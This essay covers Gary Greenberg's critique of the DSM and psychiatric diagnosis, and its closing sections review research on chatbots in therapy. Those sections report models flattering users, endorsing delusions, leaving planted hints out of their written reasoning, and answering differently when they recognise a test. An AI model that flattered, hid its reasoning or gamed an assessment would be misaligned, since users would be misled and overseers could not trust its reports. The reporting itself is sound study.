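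Frances changed his mind at a party in May 2009, when the psychiatrist Will Carpenter described a diagnosis his group was considering, "psychosis risk syndrome." It would apply mostly to adolescents who sometimes heard voices or had jumbled thoughts but never fully lost touch with reality. Carpenter hoped that early treatment might prevent a full psychosis, much as doctors monitor cholesterol to prevent heart disease. But research suggested that only about a quarter of them would ever become psychotic. Frances expected doctors to give many of the others antipsychotic drugs, which can cause obesity and diabetes.

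Frances thought he had already helped cause one such disaster. Soon after DSM-IV appeared, doctors began diagnosing bipolar disorder, an illness of extreme highs and lows, in children who had never had a manic episode. Within a dozen years, the number of children with the diagnosis had risen fortyfold. Frances's committee had rejected a proposal to limit the diagnosis to adults, and he believed the limit would have prevented the fad.

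The association accused Frances of "pride of authorship" and pointed out that his royalties would end when the new edition came out. He put them at about $10,000 a year, while DSM-IV had earned the association $100 million. Frances got some of what he wanted. He and Spitzer urged the trustees to consider an oversight committee. The committee recommended a delay, and the association postponed publication by a year but denied that Frances had influenced the decision. It also renamed psychosis risk syndrome and put it in a section for conditions that need more study.

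### How the association revised the manual

Planning for the DSM-5 began in 1999, with the aim of bringing the manual into line with advances in brain science, according to *The Book of Woe by Gary Greenberg* in the Los Angeles Review of Books. From 2008, thirteen groups of about ten experts each considered changes to one family of disorders and sent proposals to a task force. The task force put a draft online in February 2010, received about 8,000 comments, and tested revised criteria on patients before the trustees reviewed the result.

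Greenberg spent two years following this work, according to Kirkus Reviews. The people he interviewed thought the planners wanted more than the science could support. Regier hoped clinicians would rate the severity of each disorder on a standard test, and that the ratings would eventually show where normal suffering ends and illness begins. Even Frances liked the idea in principle. But Michael First, a Columbia psychiatrist, told Greenberg that many of the tests seemed not to have been validated in the real world, and that insurers could use a bad test to refuse payment for patients who scored too low. When Greenberg asked how many tests were usable, Regier declined to say.

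E. Jane Costello, a Duke researcher, resigned from the childhood disorders group because she thought the proposals had little basis in new findings. The association replied that the revision drew on forty years of research that had cost billions of dollars. Most of the other insiders who complained to Greenberg did so anonymously, which makes their remarks hard to assess. James Scully, the association's medical director, said that the confidentiality agreement only protected intellectual property and that no earlier revision had been so open. The online draft supports his second point, but it gave outsiders only the proposals and not the arguments behind them.

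### The field trials

The association tested the draft criteria at eleven academic centers in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* reports how well they agreed on 23 diagnoses, using a statistic called kappa that corrects for lucky agreement:

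kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the clinicians did no better than chance.

| Diagnosis | Kappa | The trial's label |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | Very good |
| Posttraumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | Very good |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | Good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | Good |
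| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | Good |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | Questionable |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | Questionable |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | about 0 | Unacceptable |

In all, reliability was very good for five diagnoses, good for nine, questionable for six and unacceptable for three. If each clinician diagnoses depression in 30 percent of patients, roughly the average across the four sites that tested it, a kappa of 0.28 means that the second clinician will confirm about half of the first's depression diagnoses. By chance, the second would confirm 30 percent. For posttraumatic stress disorder, with a prevalence of about 44 percent, the second clinician would confirm about four in five. Results also varied by site, with a kappa for bipolar I disorder of 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio.

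David Kupfer, who chaired the task force, and Helena Kraemer, the trials' chief methodologist, defended the results in *What We Learned From DSM-5 Field Trials*, published in Psychiatric News. The DSM-IV researchers had screened their patients carefully and specially trained the clinicians, whereas the DSM-5 trials took patients as they came and let clinicians work as usual. Kupfer and Kraemer therefore considered the lower scores "the truer picture." This is a good defense of the trials, but it makes the diagnosis look worse, because the criteria for depression had hardly changed, except that an exception for recently bereaved people was removed. Doctors had presumably been disagreeing this much for years. Florian Seemüller, a Munich psychiatrist, called the reliability of the depression criteria "very disappointing" in *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views on the new edition.

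Greenberg had overestimated the manual's reliability. He wrote in *Wired* that two doctors who observe a patient carefully and consult the checklists will usually agree. But his main objection was to the manual's validity, meaning whether a diagnosis identifies a real condition, which agreement between doctors cannot establish. The field trial report makes the same distinction: clinicians can agree that a patient has a fever without identifying a specific disease.

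### From construct to fact

Greenberg's argument begins with the lack of biological tests. He told Kory that the brain is too complex for the tools psychiatrists have, so they group symptoms that tend to occur together and give the group a name. Greenberg calls the result a construct, and says the psychiatrists who write the DSM agree with him and privately describe its disorders as "useful constructs" or "fictive placeholders."

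The DSM reads like a scientific text, so patients, judges and insurers take its categories for things found in nature, a mistake known as reification. Psychiatrists tend to answer that everyone in the field knows better. Greenberg replies that people outside the field have to live with the diagnoses. Spitzer was frank with him about how DSM-III had rescued the profession's reputation. "If you open it up," he said in Greenberg's essay *The Cult of DSM* (Psychotherapy Networker, 2014), "it looks like they must know something."

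In *The Book of Woe*, Greenberg imagines a parent who has taken a defiant, raging child to doctor after doctor. One finally says the boy has bipolar disorder, a chemical problem like diabetes that only a bad parent would leave untreated. The drug calms the boy, but his weight rises to twice what it should be, and sugar appears in his urine. Then the parent learns that drug companies had paid doctors who promoted the diagnosis. Joseph Biederman of Harvard, an influential advocate for the diagnosis, had failed to disclose money from Johnson & Johnson, which made the antipsychotic Risperdal. *The New York Times* reported that he had told the company his proposed trial in young children "will support" the drug's safety and effectiveness.

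The parent in this story agreed to the drug partly because of the comparison with diabetes. If the doctor had said that nobody knew what was wrong, but that a drug with serious side effects might quiet the boy, some parents would have refused and others would have accepted with a clearer idea of what they were agreeing to. The example is weaker evidence against diagnosis itself, because many of these children had not met the criteria for mania, and doctors who followed the manual more strictly would have diagnosed fewer of them. DSM-5 offered another remedy, a new diagnosis for children with severe and frequent outbursts, which Frances also opposed.

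Once people accept a category as real, they come to depend on it. Lawyers cite the DSM when they argue about how much a defendant is to blame, and parents cite it to get help for a child at school. People also use its terms to describe themselves. Someone who has to wash the dishes before going out might tell a friend, "I'm just so OCD." Insurers pay for therapy only if the patient has a disorder. A former president of the association told Greenberg about a patient he had treated for a couple of months before his secretary needed a diagnosis for the bill. He looked in the manual and chose obsessive-compulsive disorder. The diagnosis did not change the treatment, and when Greenberg asked what it had been worth, the psychiatrist said, "I got paid."

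Greenberg, too, had been putting DSM codes on insurance forms for thirty years, and he calls this pouring a lie into the foundation of a relationship that depends on truth. His compromise, which he explains in the 2014 essay, is to join no insurer's network and have clients pay him directly. His starting rate is $140 an hour, but clients pay about $95 on average. If they want reimbursement, he warns them that he will have to diagnose a mental illness. He asks couples which of them is going to be the mentally ill one. Then he takes down the DSM and lets them help choose the diagnosis. This is more honest with the client but not with the insurer. Greenberg himself calls the practice "essentially corrupt," but it gets therapy to people who could not otherwise afford it.

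### What he accepts, and the charge of "anti-psychiatry"

*The Book of Woe* includes a voicemail from a former patient, whom Greenberg calls Sandy. Years earlier, therapy had helped Sandy overcome severe anxiety and come out as gay. Now he was calling from a hotel a thousand miles from his last known home to say that his parents had sucked the bones out of his body. Greenberg had no doubt that Sandy was psychotic and needed help, but he says that neither he nor psychiatrists know whether disease is the best way to understand what had happened to Sandy.

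Elsewhere he goes further toward the medical view. He told Kory that some mood disorders, and "certainly the autism spectrum," are bad luck in the same sense as type 1 diabetes, and that patients like these may do best to accept a vulnerability and learn to manage it. He objects, as he does with depression, that doctors cannot tell who these patients are and so apply the medical model to everyone. He also said that only a small minority of people with mental illness, even severe mental illness, have a disease in this classic sense. But he cannot know how small the group is if nobody can tell which patients have a brain disease.

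His statement to Kory that "none of the categories in the DSM are valid" is also too sweeping. The manual covers dementia, which often has visible causes in the brain, and narcolepsy, which doctors can confirm in some patients by testing spinal fluid. The claim is much stronger for depression and generalized anxiety.

Regier gave a better reply than most of Greenberg's critics when he pointed out that doctors define diabetes by a level of blood sugar and have moved the threshold over time. Greenberg accepted this in *Wired* and added that all diseases are partly statistical constructs. The comparison only partly supports psychiatry, because psychiatric diagnoses lack a measurement like blood sugar.

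Jeffrey Lieberman, who became president of the association in 2013, called Greenberg a writer of "anti-psychiatrist screeds," according to The Sun. Asked how he answers the charge of attacking the profession, Greenberg said, "I don't." He thinks psychiatry has been embattled for so long that some of its members hear any criticism as an attack. He rejects the "anti-psychiatry" label because he has no objection to medicating patients and accepts evidence that disorders like schizophrenia have a biological basis. He wants psychiatrists to admit what they don't know, though he recognizes that doing so may damage the profession.

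The label doesn't fit his views, but it is easy to see how he got it. *The Book of Woe* opens with drapetomania, a disease that a Southern doctor invented before the Civil War to explain why slaves ran away. Greenberg apologizes for the "cheap shot," then explains that he means "apologize" in the ancient Greek sense of defending himself.

Some reviewers praised the book highly. Scientific American's *MIND Reviews* called it "a landmark book about a landmark book." A psychiatrist writing in Tikkun praised its "relentless and brilliant exegesis" and thought that DSM-5 had kept much the same scheme despite years of promises of fundamental change, but allowed that some patients do seem to have something biologically wrong with them. Frances, whose complaints had given Greenberg his story, objected that Greenberg had made him into a ventriloquist's dummy by putting Greenberg's own tone into Frances's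 voice.

Scully and Regier defended the manual but claimed less for it than its reputation would suggest. Scully told Greenberg that it "will always be provisional," and Regier said that it was "not on stone tablets." Greenberg answered that insurers, juries and patients are not ready to hear this, and that psychiatrists are not ready to give up the authority that comes from seeming certain.

### The search for a replacement

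The most consequential critic of the DSM was Thomas Insel, who directed the National Institute of Mental Health, the main funder of psychiatric research in the United States. In 2010, he told Greenberg that the institute would probably put its money into transforming diagnosis by 2020 instead of improving the existing system. In 2013, as Greenberg recounts in Psychotherapy Networker, Insel acknowledged that the DSM's categories lack validity and said the institute would stop requiring researchers to use them. Its own program, the Research Domain Criteria, encourages studies of functions such as fear and arousal, which cut across the usual diagnoses.

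Greenberg cites this as support, and it does support him on validity. But Insel gave up on the DSM because he expected neuroscience to produce something better, and Greenberg doubts that it can. He told Kory that explaining why a drug lifts someone's mood would require an account of how the brain produces consciousness, and "that's just not going to happen."

So far neither the hope nor the doubt has been proved right. No new system for clinicians had arrived by the end of 2020, and in 2026 they still use DSM-5-TR, a revision of the 2013 manual. They also still argue about what belongs in it. In *Should Postpartum Psychosis Be Included in the DSM?*, Mirhom (2026) argues for listing postpartum psychosis as a separate disorder. The manual now covers it by adding a note about timing to other diagnoses.

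A successor to the DSM-5 has been announced, and Psychiatric Times' *Morning Coffee & Updates* (2026) lists the announcement among the year's most exciting news. Writing for Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, Sears (2026) describes an editorial on the manual in *Is It Time to Rethink Psychiatry's Diagnostic Bible?* The editorial argues that more categories and biological markers will not solve the manual's deeper problems, and that diagnosis should center on personal experience, relationships and social context, which is close to Greenberg's position. But *What Makes Us Human?* (Eyre, 2026), a commentary written with two colleagues for a mainstream psychiatric publication, also says that the profession has concentrated on measurable symptoms and largely avoided the question in its title.

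### *Scotland* and the later essays

In 2016, The Sun's interviewer called *Scotland* Greenberg's most recent book, while the magazine's introduction credited him with four books. Those four are *The Self on the Shelf*, *The Noble Lie*, *Manufacturing Depression* and *The Book of Woe*. *Scotland* first appeared in September 2014 as a 27-page e-book, and its author's note also gave the total as four, with *The Book of Woe* the latest. A small press issued an expanded 80-page paperback a month later. If *Scotland* counts as a book, he had published five by 2016.

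Greenberg's *Scotland* is a memoir about the Connecticut town of that name, where he lives. According to the publisher's description (Greenberg, 2014), two registered sex offenders moved there in the spring of 2013, as *The Book of Woe* was coming out, and frightened residents gathered in a school gym to blame Greenberg. The book has little to do with diagnosis, but he drew on it when The Sun asked him about mental illness and community. He thinks isolation causes some of the distress that psychiatrists treat, and that the nineteenth-century asylums, for all their abuses, began from the decent idea that very ill people should have somewhere to go and someone to look after them.

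Greenberg returned to the placebo effect in "What if the Placebo Effect Isn't a Trick?", which *The New York Times Magazine* published in 2018. He wrote about Ted Kaptchuk, a Harvard researcher who studies the healing effect of medical rituals, and Kathryn Hall, a molecular biologist who had linked a gene to the strength of people's placebo responses. In a 2008 trial, Kaptchuk and his colleagues compared sham acupuncture with a waiting list in patients with irritable bowel syndrome. After three weeks, 62 percent of those treated by a warm, attentive practitioner reported adequate relief, compared with 44 percent of those treated by a businesslike one and 28 percent of those on the waiting list. The waiting list makes this trial better evidence of a placebo effect than Greenberg's own fish-oil trial, which had no untreated group. The results also give some support to his belief that a therapist's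 attention helps patients heal, at least for symptoms that patients report themselves.

The following year, *The Atlantic* published his review of Anne Harrington's *Mind Fixers*, a history of psychiatry's search for the biology of mental illness. In the review, headlined "Psychiatry's Incurable Hubris," he complained that the profession still did not want to admit how little it had found.

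## Writing about technology and ChatGPT, 2011 to 2026

In March 2011 The Nation published Greenberg's "My Monster, My Self," an essay on two books about life online. One was *The Shallows* by Nicholas Carr, who, according to The Hedgehog Review (2011), rejects the comforting idea that technologies are only tools and that we control them. The other was *Hamlet's BlackBerry* by William Powers, a former Washington Post writer who worried about what smartphones were doing to his family. The Christian Science Monitor's article on the book says Powers is no Luddite and is as attached to his cellphone as anyone.

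The essay's subheading calls people with handheld screens "prosthetic gods" and raises the question of whether they are also monsters. The phrase comes from Freud, who wrote in 1930 that tools make people magnificent but have not grown onto them and still cause them trouble. Editors usually write subheadings, so this one is better evidence of the essay's theme than of Greenberg's opinion of either book. Two months later he reviewed David Brooks's *The Social Animal* for the same magazine, which summed up the book as a "lumpy hybrid of fable, neuroscience and social engineering."

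### What he concedes to Kaczynski

Greenberg returned to technology in 2023, in the essay he wrote for The Point after Ted Kaczynski's death. He heard the news on a day when smoke from Canadian wildfires covered much of the country and his wife's asthma was flaring up. He writes that he had to suppress his "inner Unabomber," who was close to outrage that politicians had ignored forty years of warnings about the climate. He concedes that Kaczynski was right on one point, that "technological civilization" may well destroy us.

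Greenberg conceded little else to Kaczynski. He called mailing bombs to strangers evil, and he was not sure Kaczynski was right that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system." He also condemned the appetite for chaos he saw in Kaczynski and Donald Trump, then a former president, because neither man connected it to any hope of a better world. Kaczynski had once written to him that revolutionary change requires polarization, "not reform and compromise," and Greenberg thought American politicians were now creating that polarization.

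His example supports a weaker conclusion than Kaczynski's. If leaders failed by ignoring scientists, better leaders might have prevented some of the damage, and reform is worth attempting. Wildfire smoke is also not evidence for Kaczynski's main complaint, that technology destroys freedom.

### ChatGPT as a patient

*The New Yorker* published Greenberg's "Putting ChatGPT on the Couch" in 2025. Over several weeks, he acted as therapist to the chatbot, which he named Casper. This account is secondhand and not detailed enough to judge his conclusions.

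The project would suit a therapist who had given up writing about his patients, since a chatbot has no trust to violate. It also risks reification, a problem with the DSM that he had spent years describing, because readers may take a chatbot's fluent talk about its conflicts as proof that the conflicts are real. Both connections are inferences from his earlier work.

Developers first train a chatbot to predict the next words in a vast body of writing, which includes memoirs, therapy transcripts and many stories about machines that resent their makers. They then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers. When someone plays the therapist, the chatbot is likely to respond as a patient with an interesting inner conflict. Some of its output in that role may be true. Developers do train chatbots to refuse certain requests, for example, but a chatbot can generate that fact from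 published articles without access to its own workings.

Greenberg had once judged Kaczynski's sanity largely from letters. That was risky, but he could at least assume that the writer had a mind, whereas it is an open question whether a chatbot has one.

### Other chatbots on the couch

In *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues carried out a larger and more controlled version of the same exercise. They cast ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients, asked them questions from a list meant for human clients, and promised to keep them "safe, supported and heard." Although no prompt suggested that training had been traumatic, the chatbots generated life stories that described early training as a chaotic childhood and safety testing as a betrayal. Gemini compared its training to "waking up in a room where a billion televisions are on at once." Anthropic's Claude repeatedly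 declined the role and turned the conversation back to the human.

The researchers then ran 525 sessions, varying conditions such as the therapist's manner and whether the chatbot could see its earlier answers. In 100 of these, they gave the chatbots a seven-question anxiety scale that Robert Spitzer, the editor of DSM-III, helped devise. With a warm therapist, 80 percent of sessions produced a score that would count as moderate or severe anxiety in a person. The figure was 96 percent with a therapist in the style of cognitive therapy, and zero with a neutral therapist or one who kept firm boundaries.

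ChatGPT's scores also depended on how the researchers presented the questions. In one mode, it scored 12 out of 21 when they asked the questions one by one, but zero when they pasted in the whole questionnaire, which it often identified as a known test. If a person's anxiety scores changed this much with the format, a clinician would stop trusting them.

The life stories were more consistent than the scores. Themes of constraint and judgment appeared even when each question started a new conversation, and they continued after the researchers flatly contradicted the story. They also appeared in a performance review unrelated to therapy. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that a therapist draws out the whole story through a long, leading conversation. It does not show that the story is true, because the same training would tend to produce the same story whether or not there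 was any experience behind it. Khadangi and colleagues do not claim that the chatbots are conscious or suffer.

If these results carry over to Greenberg's sessions, his manner helped determine how troubled Casper seemed. Freud's followers examined their countertransference to guard against this kind of influence. The risk is greater with a chatbot, because a human patient has a life outside the room that may contradict the therapist's theory.

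### Looking inside the model

Talking for longer would not solve the problem. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) argues that conversation alone cannot distinguish real introspection from confabulation, a plausible account that the speaker has made up. Lindsey works at Anthropic and could test the internal workings of its models, which a therapist cannot do.

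Lindsey records a model's internal activity while it processes text in capital letters, then subtracts the activity that ordinary text produces. The difference is a pattern that roughly represents "all caps." He adds this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it did, and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. It answered before the pattern had affected any of its words, so it could not have inferred this from its own output.

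The two best models, both from 2025, did this about 20 percent of the time under the most favorable settings. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable." He also warns that even a successful trial verifies only that the model detected the concept and named it. Claude's added remark that the thought felt "overly intense" may be embellishment, and a therapy session consists almost entirely of such remarks.

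Other research has also produced mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a model that predicted its own behavior better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. This suggests that the first model had some information about itself that an observer lacked. But when researchers planted hints in a question, models used the hints, and their written reasoning mentioned this in only a minority of cases.

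*Don't Ask* (2026) examines what happens when researchers ask models to rate their own states with a number. Changing a model's internal activity in an emotional direction changed the rating as expected, so the rating had some connection to the model's internal state. But it often matched a different state better than the one in the question, and asking the question changed the state being rated. The paper advises against using such a rating as a measure unless researchers can show that it tracks the state as it was before they asked.

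A chatbot's account of itself may still be true. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to make choices that reflected a hidden preference, without training them to describe it. After enough training, the models' descriptions of the preference became accurate. Models with accurate descriptions also used more of the same internal mechanisms for choosing and describing. Researchers may therefore be able to check some self-reports without trusting the words, at least for simple preferences in a laboratory, but a report of shame about one's upbringing is much harder to check.

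### Flattery

Therapists have a further reason for caution, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the advice of 11 models with human advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often. The researchers also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. For every post, the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them.

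In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering chatbot or one that would disagree with them. After eight rounds, the flattered group rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated their chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Companies that train chatbots on users' approval therefore have little reason to remove the flattery.

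The study concerned personal advice, so applying it to Greenberg's sessions is another inference. But a chatbot will probably agree with any interpretation a therapist offers it. Human patients often disagree, which is one of the few ways a therapist learns that he is wrong.

### Allen Frances and Harvey Lieberman

Allen Frances, the psychiatrist whose complaints about DSM-5 gave Greenberg material for a book, now writes about chatbots. His commentary *How Would ChatGPT Spend One Day as a Human?* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) reproduces ChatGPT's answer to the title question. The imaginary day ends with sleep, "trusting I'll wake up or I won't." Frances thinks this implies that ChatGPT is aware of death and perhaps afraid of it.

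That is a poor inference. He had asked for a story about being human for a day, and such stories commonly end with a hint of death. Frances himself gives the better explanation in the same piece when he notes that developers have trained chatbots to mimic human thought and speech.

He was more careful a year later in an interview with Webb (2026), *Dr. Allen Frances on Mental Health Chatbots and the Future of Therapy*. He said chatbots "can convincingly fake empathy" but cannot feel it, and that only a fine line separates helpful empathy from dangerous flattery. He would keep them away from people with severe mental illness, dementia, addictive tendencies or long-standing isolation, and from religious and political extremists. He also warned that conversations with a chatbot lack the legal protection given to those with a therapist, so a court could demand the record.

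However, Frances does not want therapists to reject chatbots. He cites an estimate that a billion people need mental health help and only a million clinicians are available. Many patients already consult a chatbot between sessions without telling their therapist. Frances proposes that therapist and patient write the chatbot's instructions together, so that it supports the therapy instead of secretly competing with it. He expects this to become normal and has a forthcoming book for clinicians. The plan is sensible, but his assurance that anyone can quickly set up a "useful and safe" assistant goes beyond the evidence.

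Harvey Lieberman, a clinical psychologist (not the Jeffrey Lieberman who attacked Greenberg), reversed Greenberg's arrangement by using ChatGPT to examine his own thoughts. He did this at 81, for fifteen minutes to two hours at a time, over about a year. MindSite News' *A Veteran Psychologist Finds ChatGPT to Be a Worthy Thought Partner* recounts that in his essay for *The New York Times* he called it a "cognitive prosthesis" that helped him sort ideas and interrupted his obsessive loops. When it drew a wrong conclusion about his feelings, he reminded himself that it was just a machine. In a passage quoted on the blog New Savanna (2025), he concludes that ChatGPT "wasn't a therapist, although it sometimes was therapeutic."

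Lieberman's claim is the easiest of the three to defend, because it does not depend on what goes on inside the chatbot. A diary can also help people think, even though it understands nothing. But Lieberman had spent decades learning to notice wrong conclusions about people's feelings. A lonely or frightened user may not have that skill, so his experience is a weak guide to theirs.

### The evidence on chatbot therapy

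The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that a Dartmouth team had been developing since 2019 with advice from psychologists and psychiatrists. The participants had major depression or generalized anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 participants access to Therabot for four weeks and compared them with 104 who had no access, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

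Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among Therabot users with depression and 31 percent among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19 percent among users at risk of an eating disorder. These figures measure the change in users' own scores, so they include any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot.

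This trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so it had untreated patients but no placebo, the reverse of Greenberg's fish-oil trial. The Therabot users knew they were getting something new and may have improved partly because they expected to. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a review, calls the trial important but recommends larger ones that compare chatbots with an active alternative. It also notes that people in the eating-disorder group were at risk but did not yet have an established disorder.

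An ordinary chatbot would be a suitable alternative. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessment alone. But this was a pilot, and a trial of that size could easily miss a modest difference between the two chatbots.

Results elsewhere are uneven. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies, which consistently found short-term improvement in depression but had mixed results for anxiety. In one, college students who used the chatbot Woebot for two weeks improved more on depression than students who received only information, by about 0.44 standard deviations, but the two groups did not differ significantly on anxiety. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot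 shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, describes a chatbot that did not help women with either problem around pregnancy and birth.

In *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, Dolan (2026) reports that psychologists scored a chatbot's sessions on a scale made for human therapists. The chatbot scored well on empathy but had trouble adapting cognitive behavioral techniques to the individual. This complicates Greenberg's view that much of the healing in therapy comes from the therapist's loving attention. If patients improve with a program that only imitates attention, feeling attended to may be enough, at least for some symptoms and for a while. Greenberg could fairly answer that by healing he means more than a few weeks of lower symptom scores.

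Even Therabot's developers do not want it to replace therapists yet. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who was first author of the trial, told Dartmouth that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health." In August 2026 he described a more modest use to the Valley News, a local newspaper, in a story that VTDigger also ran as *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). A patient assigned to face something frightening between sessions could take the chatbot along for guidance, much like the assistant Frances has in mind.

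### Evidence of harm

Columbia University researchers wrote prompts in the voices of people with delusions and gave them to several versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. About half the replies were appropriate, according to Columbia Magazine's *Your Chatbot Is a Terrible Therapist. Here's Why* (2026). The rest tended to praise the delusion or offer help in acting on it, and the free versions did worst. When a prompt was written as if by a woman who was sure that a clone had replaced her husband, ChatGPT offered to help her "spot the clues."

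These tests show what chatbots generate, but not how it affects readers. The researchers have no reason to think that a chatbot alone can cause psychosis. They suspect that chatbots make matters worse for people who are already close to a breakdown, and they want larger studies to find out.

Nobody knows how common such harm is. An August 2026 review in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* found 119 papers on the ways chatbots might damage mental health and sorted the possible harms into 22 types. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), the reviewers concluded that much of this work is speculative and that it is still unclear how often problems such as flattery occur and how they affect users.

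NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT before her death. She didn't tell her therapist, her best friend or her parents, to whom she was close. One case cannot show whether the chatbot made her death more likely, but it supports Frances's advice that clinicians should ask every patient how often they talk to a chatbot, and about what.
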